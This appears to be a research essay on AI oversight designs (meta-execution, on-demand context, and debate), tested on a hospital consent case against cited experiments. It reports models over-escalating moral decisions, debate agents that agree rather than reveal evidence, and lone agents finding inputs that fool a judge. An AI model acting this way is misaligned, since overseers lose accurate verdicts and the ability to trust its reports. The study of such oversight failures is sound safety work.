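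The sketch did not reach the reading in which the undisciplined children tended to be restless. Christiano said the group would have to go much deeper to find it, either by searching a database for that idiomatic use or by checking nearby meanings the speaker might have confused with the literal one. He added that he could have missed another grammatical reading, since he had not worked through the whole tree. Wei Dai had expected a group like this to take language too literally without noticing. The sketch doesn't do much to relieve that worry, because references let the copies combine meanings already found but did not help them suspect that there was another.

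### A value stored as a tree

Christiano thought values could take the same form. A typical entry might begin "In situations with character {x} the user mostly cares about {y}", then add that this could change if one could influence any of {z}. One item under {z} might concern significant effects on the amount of morally relevant experience. That phrase would refer to a large tree, which no copy has to read in full, containing all the facts the user would consult in judging such effects and the conditions under which the user would change their mind.

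For the discharge letter, {x} could be "someone close to the patient asks for medical papers" and {y} could be "carers knowing what to do". One item under {z} could be a withdrawal of consent, with the rule that a withdrawal form is a reason to refuse if the patient signed it and a reason to ask the patient if somebody else did. In the steps below, #C is the file and #E is the patient.

| What the copy reads | Reply |
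|---|---|
| Does any record in #C report withdrawn consent? | Yes, on form #F |
| Who signed #F? Search #C. | #D |
| Are #D and #E the same person? | No |
| What does rule #G advise if someone else signed? | #H |

#H stands for "ask the patient", so the group now gets the case right. To answer the second question, a copy still has to read record 31, just as before. Earlier, someone asked that copy whether its record had any bearing on the request, and it honestly said no. Now someone asks whether the record names the person who signed a particular form, and the copy says yes.

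The same tree also handles the file that the scoring method failed on. In that file, the patient told a nurse in person not to inform the sister, and the partner signed only for lost property. The search finds a withdrawal but no form, so the rule about signatures never comes up, and the group correctly refuses.

All of this relies on someone having already written the rule. This is why Saunders wrote in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that an AI trained this way learns from reasoning humans have already made explicit, and no longer learns from humans how to reason.

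Wei Dai asked where the format of such a preference record would come from. Linguists already have data structures for the meaning of a sentence, which a group could borrow. In the standard theory of value, each outcome gets a score and the best action is the one with the highest average score. Wei Dai doubted that this theory could represent views that change with new information, or provide a way to update them. He saw three options: people could develop a better theory before training, the group could develop one before it tried to learn anyone's values, or the copies could improvise. Christiano chose improvising. He thought an AI would be in a similar position to people, who start with informal ideas of what they value and make them more precise over time.

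Wei Dai did not find this very reassuring, since a person starts with inherited and learned expectations about what people want, but the copies may be unable to use theirs. He also wondered how an overseer who invents a method for learning values could know its limits. Christiano agreed that recognizing one's own mistakes may be hard, but saw no reason to expect a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. He wanted an AI that could at least discuss this risk with people and act sensibly given its limited abilities.

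### Which abilities come back

References restore composition by letting a copy combine results that would be too large or too dangerous for it to read. Ought notes that splitting tasks and passing references is enough, in principle, to carry out any computation, because each copy can perform one step of a Turing machine while the tape stays behind references. References also let the group keep a preference record of any size, and let a copy apply a rule from that record to facts it has not read. A hospital could store ten thousand exceptions to its consent policy this way, and each copy would see only the one it needed.

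Copies partly regain the ability to understand the request, one of the four abilities that good verdicts require. A copy can ask what the sister needs the letter for if the group has a procedure that includes this question. Copies also get slightly better at knowing when their judgment is unreliable. A copy that finds no entry for the present situation can say so, and one that runs out of budget can explain what it couldn't check. Neither report helps when an entry fits but is wrong for the case.

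References do not restore the ability to notice that an unlabeled fact matters. Suppose the file also contains a record that the partner has changed the locks. Someone reading the whole file might wonder whether the partner is cutting the patient off from the family, and would make sure to ask the patient in private. A copy that reads only this record and is asked whether it reports a withdrawal of consent or a signature will answer no to both. If asked whether anything looks worrying, the copy may reasonably suppose that somebody lost a key. The group could add a rule about locks afterwards, but the warning sign in the next case might be a canceled phone contract.

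The copies can also recover some ability to weigh concerns, for example when a preference record already states which concern comes first in a certain kind of situation. A new conflict is harder, because a copy that reads "which is worse, {a} or {b}?" can't answer without opening a reference. It can split each side into smaller considerations, but someone eventually has to compare them. Christiano allowed that this splitting may stop at questions short enough to put to a person in twenty seconds, which the person answers by intuition and can't explain. The copies can still answer such a question if it fits within the overseer's limit, but passing references won't produce an intuition that depends on seeing the whole situation at once.

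The same doubt applies to arguments. Instead of reading an argument, a copy could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b]. Christiano believed people could find procedures that were more accurate than consulting their intuitions and at least slightly more abstract. But he also thought the group might be unable to evaluate arguments this way and would then have to read them directly. That would bring back much of the input the scheme was meant to avoid.

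### Skills harder to learn than the task

Even if the copies can do the work in principle, a trained model has to learn their part in it. Wei Dai objected that the parts may be harder to learn than the whole task. In 2018, machine learning could produce a good translator from pairs of sentences, but not a model that applied linguistics well enough to work out a translation step by step. An amplified group that translates by analyzing phrases would need this harder skill first, and might translate worse than a model trained directly on sentence pairs.

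Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on amplification: learning all the subtasks cannot be much harder than learning the task itself. Without this restriction, he said, the problem would be mostly trivial, because a large enough imaginary group could do all the research on safe AI and then hand its decisions to the AI it designed.

Wei Dai then offered a task that seems to break the restriction, predicting some property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might have the copies run a simulation, which is far harder to learn than the prediction, while one who doesn't would need the copies to invent quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that the group didn't have to do either, because it could find whatever structure lets an ordinary trained model make the prediction. Sometimes that structure would be a rule of thumb that works for no visible reason, and then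 somebody would have to show that using it is safe.

Wei Dai asked why one would look for unexplained rules inside meta-execution if the overseer could train a separate model on the measurements and consult it. Christiano agreed that the final scheme would probably not do this work in two places. He thought there were more natural ways to combine the two, and that the group would still need to be able to check most of what such a model had learned.

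The translation example is dated, because current language models can translate a sentence and also explain its idioms or break down its structure. For value judgments, the intermediate skill would be saying in advance which further facts would strengthen or weaken a reason. Recent models are fairly reliable at listing the morally relevant features of a short case. But a copy that has only record 12 must name the features of records it hasn't seen, which looks harder than judging the full file.

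### Finding out which copy was wrong

In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised the problem of correcting mistakes in meta-execution. When an ordinary neural network mistranslates a sentence, training works backward through the network and adjusts each part according to its contribution to the error. But in meta-execution the overseer is fixed, and there is no obvious way to tell which part of an enormous tree led to the bad translation.

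Saunders proposed tracing the error down from the top question, where the user has supplied the right answer, by finding which subquestion's answer would have to change to produce it, then doing the same for that subquestion. Wei Dai replied with the example of an ambiguous sentence, where one large subtree estimates the probability of meaning A and another estimates the probability of meaning B. If the group picks the wrong meaning, almost anything in either subtree might be at fault. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and feel that it doesn't make sense, but the copies can't, because they never see enough of the sentence.

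Saunders thought the search could still be feasible. If the copies look up their methods and background facts in a shared record, changing an entry can fix any mistake, and a single backward pass visits each step only once. Where several inputs might have caused a mistake, the group could adjust all of them a little and try again, as in neural network training. He conceded that messages, unlike a network's weights, do not change by small amounts, and that trying combinations of changes could take exponentially long.

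He gave the example of an overseer who does not know that vases break. It looks for information about vases, finds none, and lets one fall. After a complaint, it works out that knowing vases are breakable would have led to a better decision, and adds this to the record. The next time, the same search returns a warning. He and Wei Dai could not settle whether the overseer could work out what was missing in a reasonable time when each copy understands so little of the original decision.

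Christiano expected to add each failure to a store of experience and trust the procedure that makes decisions from that store, rather than rely on tracing. The aim was to make fewer errors than an ordinary trained model in the first place. Wei Dai asked how such a procedure could supply a missing concept, such as implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it. If the answer is that the group would discover the concept through scientific research, then no example could count against meta-execution, because its defenders could always give that answer. Christiano replied that the ordinary model copes somehow without scientific research, and that the group should use the same method. He admitted that finding that method would take some trial and error, which he called "scary business" because it brings back the usual risks of machine learning.

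The wrong refusal in the hospital case shows why tracing is especially difficult for value judgments. Suppose the sister complains and the hospital tells the group that it should have asked the patient. A copy that works backward finds only answers that were right given what each copy had read, so correcting any of them would teach the wrong lesson. The mistake was that nobody asked who signed the form. Saunders's method can repair this if a copy thinks to add that question to the shared record, but that requires connecting records 12 and 31, which the group was unable to do when it made the decision.

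### Whether meta-execution can work alone

When Christiano proposed the scheme in 2016, he said the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the copies helpful. In a note he added later, he said he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. He gave no reason in the note.

His later essay *Towards formalizing universality* contains the most likely one. He wanted a group of copies to be "universal", roughly meaning that you would have no reason to trust the conclusions of any simpler process over the group's. But if you limit what people may read, you lose the knowledge and skills they can use only on large inputs. An ordinary process with those skills then has knowledge the group lacks, so the group is no longer universal. This is similar to Wei Dai's argument about tacit knowledge, but here the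 problem arises within Christiano's own definition.

One response would be to judge universality from the standpoint of someone who also lacks those skills. But someone must then decide whether that standpoint is reliable enough, and Christiano saw a risk of circular reasoning. He thought this was "probably OK, but it's definitely subtle". He also wrote that a team might still misbehave on some strange inputs even if no member ever read one, so security might need further measures. References can transmit harmful inputs as well as hide them, which belongs in the discussion of other attacks.

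Neither point shows that passing references is useless. If Christiano's reason was lost skills, the remedy would be to let copies see somewhat more when they need to, or learn from people who see the whole.

### Tests with people

Christiano thought experiments could answer many questions without waiting for more powerful AI, because people can play the part of the copies. He spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic that the method could work. He was unsure, though, whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the near term.

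Ought took this much further. Its *Factored Cognition* covers a series of tools and experiments, including Patchwork, a web version called Mosaic, and an exercise in relay programming. In January 2020 Ought reported on experiments that used arguments about movie reviews to test factored evaluation, in which people check an argument one step at a time instead of judging it as a whole. Judging whether an argument fairly represents a review is closer to a value judgment than multiplying numbers is, but it is still simpler than deciding what to do about a patient's consent.

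Groups of people have also tried to solve math problems in a relay, with each person taking over from the last. They found the problems hard, and an observer said it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software was to blame. We can't conclude much from this. One commenter on Ought's work said Ought tended to choose ambitious tasks whose success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks whose failure would show the idea was wrong. The trees Christiano had in mind are also far too large for people to work through, and Ought expected to need stored answers and machine learning to approach that size.

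Ought's imagined worker has 15 minutes and reads whatever fits into that time, so the worker is a high-bandwidth overseer by Saunders's definition. Saunders pointed out that if high-bandwidth overseers cannot split tasks well, low-bandwidth ones certainly cannot. If high-bandwidth overseers succeeded, that would be encouraging, because someone might then split each 15-minute task further, but it would not show that overseers can still judge well when they see only the smaller pieces.

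Ought replaced Patchwork with Affable and later turned from human workers to language models. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, which has the same title as the earlier page, describes programs called recipes that break a task into mostly independent parts. It contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people can understand and supervise with systems trained only on their final results.

Interest in the security side faded. A user searched the forum where much of this debate took place for "meta-execution" and "security amplification" and found one passing mention in three years. Someone replied that the approach amounted to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well. But the use of labels for unread text outlasted the original scheme and has returned in language models that read long inputs by writing code to search them.

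## Requesting context on demand

With on-demand context, the overseer sees a question and a list of unopened references, opens as many as a budget allows, and then answers. Meta-execution used references so that copies could work with text they never read. Here the overseer does read some of the text, and it has to decide which pieces each case needs.

That decision is the central difficulty. An overseer who doesn't think to check who signed a withdrawal form can miss the signature even with access to the whole file, and thinking to check already requires a good part of the judgment that the repair is supposed to restore.

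### Accumulating and fresh views

In an accumulating view, opened text stays in front of the overseer, next to the question and everything opened earlier. In a fresh view, a new copy of the overseer reads the text together with a question about it, and the overseer who asked sees only the copy's report. In Ought's Patchwork, unlocking a reference adds its text to the current view, and asking a subquestion starts a fresh one.

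*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses *x* for everything written so far and Π(*x*) for the part that the model can see when it writes the next word. If the view accumulates without limit, Π(*x*) = *x*. In a fresh view, Π(*x*) is only the text of the current subproblem, and when the model finishes the subproblem, the parent receives the answer without the work. Applying Π twice gives the same result as applying it once, so looking again at a view never reveals more text.

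The two views fail in different ways on the discharge letter. An overseer with an accumulating view who opens records 12 and 31 sees both sentences together and can notice that they concern the same form. With fresh views, as in meta-execution, the copy that reads record 31 will mention the partner only if someone asks who signed the form.

An accumulating view also collects text that turns out to be irrelevant. This may be a minor problem for strong recent models, which coped with clutter in the 2026 tests by Kilov and colleagues, even when some of the added details would have mattered morally in other circumstances. The other drawback is that each time the overseer opens more context, it sees more text that an attacker may have written.

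### The discharge letter with five openings

Suppose the overseer may open five of the 40 records and keeps them all in view, but each reference gives only the record's number. The overseer has no reason to prefer one record to another, so it picks at random. The chance that record 12 is among the five is 5/40. If it is, the chance that record 31 is among the other four is 4/39. The chance of finding both is 5/40 × 4/39 = 20/1,560, or about 1.3%.

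If record 12 ends with "see record 31" and the overseer follows such notes, it sees both records whenever record 12 is among the first four it opens, because it can then use its fifth opening on record 31. The chance of that is 4/40, or 10%. Adding the small chance that it opens record 12 last, having already seen record 31, gives 10.3%.

Finally, suppose an index marks three records as "consent", including records 12 and 31. The overseer opens all three and has two openings left.

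| How the overseer chooses | Asks the patient | Refuses | Sends the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.3% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| At random, following the note in record 12 | 10.3% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| From a correct index | Nearly always | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |

The table assumes that the overseer gives the right answer on whatever evidence it has. The last column is the most worrying. The 40 low-bandwidth copies read the whole file between them, and their mistake was a refusal, which the sister could challenge. But an overseer that opens five records at random misses record 12 seven times out of eight and sends the letter. If the patient did withdraw consent, nobody can take the letter back. The overseer would have to open 29 records at random, most of the file, to have an even chance of finding both records.

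An index moves part of the judgment to whoever compiled it. On its own, record 31 shows only that the partner signed a form. To file it under "consent", the indexer must have known which form it was, perhaps from a form number or from having read record 12. This can be worthwhile, since an indexer does the work once for many later requests and can take more time over it. But an index of consent records won't lead anyone to the record about the changed locks, and a false index would misdirect every choice of which record to open.

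### What an opening is worth

Decision theory has a rule for choosing what to read, the value of information. It compares how well you expect to do if you decide now with how well you expect to do if you read first and then decide:

value of reading = expected loss if you decide now − expected loss if you read and then decide

Suppose that wrongly refusing the sister does 20 units of harm, wrongly sending the letter does 100, and asking the patient does 3 because of the delay. The overseer has opened record 12 and is 90% sure that the patient signed the form, in which case the withdrawal is real. If somebody else signed, there is a 50% chance that the patient wants the letter withheld. So the overseer is 95% sure that the patient wants it withheld.

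1. If it decides now, refusing has an expected cost of 5% of 20, which is 1. Asking costs 3 and sending costs 95, so it refuses.
2. If it first learns who signed, then nine times in ten the patient did, and refusing costs nothing.
3. One time in ten somebody else signed. Refusing would then cost 10 and sending 50, so the overseer asks the patient, at a cost of 3.
4. The expected cost after reading is therefore 0.3, and learning who signed is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

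The overseer should look if the penalty for finding out is less than 0.7. A record that couldn't change its decision, such as the patient's blood type, is worth nothing. If the overseer doesn't know which of the 39 remaining records names the signer, opening any one of them is worth only 0.7/39, or about 0.02.

Even when done correctly, the calculation can't account for possibilities the overseer hasn't considered. An overseer who has never thought that a relative might sign such a form is in effect certain that the patient did. It expects refusal to do no harm, so it puts the value of checking at zero and doesn't check. Setting aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" would help a little, because it justifies using an opening or two on broad questions, such as whether anything in the file conflicts with the form, but the overseer still wouldn't know where to look.

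A rule that scores records one at a time would also undervalue facts that matter only in combination. Before the overseer has seen record 12, record 31 wouldn't change the decision to send, so the rule would rank it at the bottom. The rule has to score sequences of records instead, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly as they get longer. An overseer could open five of 40 records in about 79 million different sequences.

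Ought's notes on Patchwork mention budgets based on the value of information, but only as an idea to reconsider. The closest thing to a working version of this for moral questions comes from a project about asking people questions.

### Questions that could change a moral verdict

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask the question that could most change a moral verdict. The verdicts came from Delphi, an earlier model that reads a short description of an act and gives probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good". For "offering someone a cup of coffee", "who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler, while "when did you offer it?" probably isn't useful.

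During training, the model proposed a question, and a second model made up two answers, one that would strengthen the usual verdict and one that would weaken it. Another model merged each answer with the original description, and Delphi judged both versions. The further apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities were, the bigger the reward for the question.

This reward resembles the value of information, since a question scores well only if its answer could change the verdict. But it ignores how likely each answer is and how bad a wrong verdict would be. It also depends on the second model to generate the possible answers. A question about who signed the form would earn a reward only if that model generated an answer in which a partner signs for the patient.

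For 500 test situations, raters said whether they could think of one answer that would support their own judgment and another that would reverse it. They could do both for about 44% of the trained model's questions, compared with 37% for a model that always asked "why" and 34% for the same question-writing model without the extra training. The trained model's lead over "why" is modest, which is useful for an overseer to know. An overseer can ask "Why did the patient withdraw consent?" without knowing that forms can be forged or mistaken, and somebody who tried to answer might well discover that the patient hadn't withdrawn it.

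Pyatkin and colleagues also tried generating many questions and picking the one whose possible answers most divided Delphi's verdicts. Answers to these questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, against 25% for the trained model's questions, but raters found only 35% of the questions consequential, against 44%. So the question that most changes a model's verdict is not always one that people think matters. An overseer that chose which context to open by predicting what would change its verdict could go wrong in the same way.

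People don't agree on the best question either. When five people each wrote a question about the same situation, at least two wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. This is a reason to collect questions from several sources before using the budget, although copies of a single overseer would probably vary less than five people.

These results cover value judgments, but only about situations described in a phrase or a sentence. A person who already knows the answer is also there to give it. With a hospital file, the overseer has to find the relevant record as well as think of the question.

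Longer cases give a more mixed picture. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues also had raters judge which of two responses better identified further information that might bear on the judgment. Four of the six models beat members of the public at this on the published cases. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on the new, cluttered cases, and it was one of the three models that did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. So a model can be good at identifying missing information but poor at recognizing what matters in the text it has already read, and an overseer opening records needs both skills. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the raters judged lists of missing information that nobody then retrieved.

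Models readily say that a moral question is too uncertain for them. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of forced choices about whom to save, and let them either decide or hand the decision on. They handed it on in 68% to 100% of cases. Adding a helpful signal to the prompt raised the accuracy of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, from 39.5% to 65.1%, but it handed on 96.5% of cases with the signal and 93.5% without. High caution may be sensible for dilemmas with no agreed answer. But if an overseer's judgment of whether it needs help barely changes when it gets more information, it will have trouble deciding when it has opened enough context.

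### Knowing how much is missing

Researchers can measure the ability to ask for missing information more precisely when a problem has a single right answer. *QuestBench* (2025) uses reasoning tasks in which the right question to ask is objective and one missing fact is enough to solve each problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to problems that need up to four missing facts together. The discharge letter is more like these problems because it needs two.

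They define *k* as the size of the smallest set of facts that settles the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. In one of their examples, you know that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of identifying it, you need three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If it is a shark, the fact about gills is enough. So an overseer can't always tell in advance how many openings a case will take.

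The suite has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and a guessing game. On the logic problems, models wrongly said that nothing was missing only about 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of missing facts on more than 40% of the two-fact problems or 20% of the three-fact ones, and telling the models how many facts to pick helped only modestly. The models solved these problems correctly once they had the facts, so their weakness was in asking rather than reasoning.

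In the hospital case, a model that finds record 12 has what looks like a complete reason to refuse, and these results suggest that it would often stop looking at that point.

A bad first question usually does little harm if the second is useful. Huang and colleagues compared runs in which a model's first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points. Models also tended to collect more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns, so an overseer with five openings should generally use them one at a time and think again after each. But on some of the mathematics problems, models limited to one question per turn often stopped asking and guessed.

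The order of requests also matters. In problems built from clinical guidelines, an early finding decides which later test is relevant. Models that asked in the right order gave more accurate final answers than models that collected all the same facts in the wrong order. An overseer who opens record 31 before record 12 may dismiss it, and then has to remember it when reading record 12.

These tests used factual problems, each with one correct answer. Value judgments add a difficulty that the tests leave out, because the overseer has no list of rules for which facts would settle the matter. The main comparisons also used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the strongest, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date.

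### Searching a file through code

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built something very close to on-demand context, though their aim was to handle long inputs, not to block attacks. A recursive language model stores the input as a variable in a Python environment and gives its main model only the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The main model then writes code to search the text, print parts of it or cut it into slices. Printed text is added to the main model's view, shortened if it is long, which makes an accumulating view. The code can also call a model on a slice and store the reply, which makes a fresh view.

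They compared several versions on four kinds of task. In the GPT-5 version, the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls on slices.

| Task | GPT-5 given the whole input | Code only | Code and calls on slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Totals that depend on nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
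| Lists that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The zero in the first row means that the documents didn't fit in GPT-5's input. The third row is more useful for comparing the two views. The task there is to classify each line by its meaning and then count. A model with only code did worse than one that read everything, because without calls on slices it has to rely on keywords. When it could also use fresh copies to read the lines, it did better than the model that had read the whole file. Measured by the share of the gap restored, a repair like this would score above 1, because the reader with full access loses track of long inputs.

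That advantage depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models, using 20 questions per condition and one run of each. On the totals task, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the whole input and 60.0% with the recursive setup. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but Wang notes that in an early run the model had found the answers and lost every point for presenting them in the wrong format. Both models found a single hidden phrase every time when they read the text directly, but only 85% and 90% of the time through code. As models get better at reading long inputs, on-demand context will improve accuracy less, and the case for it will depend more on security.

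An overseer that works mostly from unopened text may assume that a record contains what such records usually contain. DeepSeek made a similar mistake in Wang's logs. When asked which "magic numbers" the text mentioned, it listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics that it remembered from training. An overseer that hasn't opened a patient's form could likewise report that the patient signed it, because patients usually do.

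In Wang's test, letting copies call further copies made results worse or no better. In the original experiments, deeper calls raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task from 58.0 to 76.0 but lowered the weaker Qwen3-Coder's score on the totals task from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder wrote faulty code more often, and the faults spread. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that errors in subtasks can corrupt the final answer, but notes that one long chain of reasoning has the same weakness.

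Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) compare accumulating and fresh views most directly, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a model, RLM-27B, to work in this setup, then gave it chains of four tasks in which it had to solve each task to receive the next. It solved 97.5% of tasks from the same set when given them one at a time, so it should have finished about 90% of the chains if earlier work did no harm. By default it kept everything in one growing view and finished 55.2%. Suggesting in the prompt that it hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered this to 47.2%. After training on examples of such handovers, it finished 77.5%.

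So fresh views can help a good deal, but a model has to learn to use them. The test also favors them, since understanding the third task required nothing from the first. Records 12 and 31 are the opposite case, where understanding the later material requires the earlier material.

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that a good setup breaks an unfamiliar task into calls that each look familiar to the model, so the model can use what it already knows. Wei Dai expected the opposite, that small pieces would make tacit knowledge harder to use. Both could be right, depending on the task. Labeling one line of a list is a familiar job even without the rest of the list, and a model trained on short lists managed much longer ones. But a judgment about consent may look familiar only with the whole story of who signed what and why. None of the recursive experiments tested judgments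 like this, because all their tasks were about finding, counting or working out facts.

### Recognizing a relevant passage and finding it

An overseer might be able to recognize that a record matters once it is open, but have no way of finding it. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) measured this gap between recognizing and finding, using searches where a passage's wording barely shows why it is relevant.

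In one task, each query was a vague recollection of an exchange in a US congressional hearing, without names, dates or phrases from the transcript. For each query, only one of 213,650 passages was correct. An agent based on GPT-5.2 searched and read in four rounds, and put the right passage in its top ten for 18.5% of queries. Looking further down its list didn't help. Given a pool of candidates that was certain to include the right passage, GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top ten for 95.7% of queries.

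Another task, closer to an overseer's work, was to find conversations in which an AI system made a particular kind of mistake that nobody mentioned. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the search agent scored 0.113 and the same model with a prepared pool scored 0.431. Letting the model rephrase the query can even make results worse. When the task was to find other texts by the same author, direct search scored 0.164 and search with rewritten queries scored 0.018, probably because the rewriting kept the topic but not the style.

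Record 31 is hard to find for the same reason. A search for "consent" won't return a sentence that says only that the partner signed a form. To build most of their test sets, Tchuindjo and colleagues had a person name the hidden property of interest and a model go through the documents once, noting that property for each. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) uses similar descriptions to train a search model. A hospital could likewise have a copy note what each record shows about who is acting for the patient. That index would catch the signature and perhaps the changed locks. Someone would still have to think of the property beforehand. These studies also tested only whether a system could find a passage, not whether it could then decide what to do.

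An overseer that can recognize what matters but can't find it would benefit most from having others search for it, such as opposing debaters who each select the pieces that support their side.

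## Letting opposed advocates choose what the overseer sees

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check directly. It can also be used to decide which pieces of a file an overseer sees. Both advocates read the whole file, and each may show the judge a few pieces. The judge doesn't have to think to ask who signed a form, for example, because the advocate whose case it helps should point it out.

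### One pixel of a cat

Before the paper came out, Christiano played three rounds of a game that Irving's idea had inspired. Two players can see an image and try to convince a judge, who can't, of what it shows. It goes roughly like this:

1. One player says that the image shows a cat, because it has pointy ears.
2. If the opponent disputes the ears, the player makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background.
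3. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel.
4. The judge looks at that pixel.

Christiano concluded that the honest player can win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images, since a group of copies can work through the same tree of claims from the pixels upward. The test was small, with only three rounds among people. A commenter also objected that the method works only when the judge can explicitly understand how the categories differ. People can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how, so an honest player couldn't break the difference down into lines and angles. This is the same problem with tacit knowledge that Wei Dai raised.

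The judge learns more from a revealed pixel than that pixel's color. A player can describe any number of pixels in words, and an opponent who knows that the description of one pixel is false can win by revealing it. If the opponent reveals nothing, the judge can take that as conceding that the descriptions are true.

Irving and his co-authors also tested a version without words, using handwritten digits. The judge saw only a few pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. Compared with showing the judge random pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

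### The premises, tested on records 12 and 31

As a way to choose context, debate relies on this argument:

1. Some fact in the file decides the case.
2. The advocate whom that fact favors can find it.
3. Showing it to the judge is cheap.
4. Once the judge sees it, its bearing on the case is clear.
5. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict after reading very little.

In the discharge-letter case, the deciding fact is records 12 and 31 together. This changes the first premise only slightly if each advocate can show one record. The second premise seems to hold for a file of 40 sentences, because an advocate who reads everything has both records from the start, but in an archive of 200,000 documents the advocate would face the same search problem as everyone else.

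Showing the judge both records uses little of a limit on reading time, since two sentences take a few seconds to read, but it may exceed a limit on information. At Shannon's rate per word, the sentences carry about 236 bits, far above the 27 that Christiano thought probably safe. For the fourth premise, the judge also has to know that both records concern the same form. A form number in each would be enough. Without one, the judge has to trust an advocate's claim that they do, or treat the opponent's silence as agreement.

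The argument also assumes that an advocate who finds the deciding fact will want to show it. Suppose one advocate argues for sending the letter and the other for refusing. The "refuse" advocate will show record 12, because otherwise the judge sends the letter. Whether the "send" advocate then shows record 31 depends on the rules. Under the harms assumed earlier, once the judge knows that somebody else signed, the expected harm is 10 for refusing, 50 for sending and 3 for asking the patient.

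| What the judge may decide | Does "send" gain by showing record 31? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send or refuse only | No, the judge refuses either way | Refuse |
| Also ask, which counts as a draw | Yes, it turns a loss into a draw | Ask |
| Also ask, which counts as a loss for both | No, "send" loses either way | Refuse |

So the same two advocates, with the same knowledge of the file, can lead the judge to the right or wrong verdict depending on how the rules score a compromise. In the first and third rows, the judge would also mistake the "send" advocate's silence for agreement. If the "refuse" advocate says that the patient signed the form, the "send" advocate has no reason to contradict this.

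The record about the changed locks is an even harder case. It is a reason to ask the patient in private, but neither advocate is arguing about how to ask.

Advocates who choose their own positions can also lose their reason to show the judge anything useful. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 rerun of the pixel experiment, had two agents choose which 4 of an image's 36 cells to show the judge, a small classifier. Under one rule, the second agent could name the same digit as the first. When it couldn't beat the first agent's answer, it agreed, which fixed the score at zero regardless of which cells they showed. In the version with two turns, the first agent named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge was right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 60.6% when the cells were chosen at random. The judge's accuracy rose to 87.8% when the second agent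 had to wait until all four cells were visible before naming a digit.

If both advocates in the hospital expect "refuse" to win, they might likewise both argue for it, and record 31 would stay in the file.

The rerun also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an answer and picks all the evidence. When the judge had learned only from random cells, a lone agent at full strength could find rare combinations that fooled it, and debate led to the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often. When the judge had trained on the evidence that each arrangement actually produces, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. On handwritten digits, that judge was right 95.8% of the time with the lone agent and 92.3% with the best form of debate. Human overseers are probably closer to the first kind of judge, since nobody can train them on millions of attempts to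 mislead them. But these results suggest that the opponent helped mainly by keeping the other agent from exploiting the judge, and added little useful evidence.

### Judges who cannot read the text

Experiments with written documents are closer to the hospital file. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, or word pieces. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge never saw the story. A program checked every quotation against the text and marked the genuine ones, and the judge was told to trust only those.

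| Judge | No help | One advocate | Two opposed advocates | Reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

A few quotations closed much of the gap between having no help and reading the story. The language model judge recovered about 0.6 of it. For people, the share is 0.97 if readers of the story would score 89% on these questions, but Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher. At 100%, the share would be 0.7.

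The judge's accuracy seems to have come mostly from the quotations. With a language model as judge, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations plus arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. The arguments helped the advocate of the wrong answer more than the advocate of the right one. If this holds for hospital files, the advocates should probably show records and say very little about them beyond pointing out which form a record refers to.

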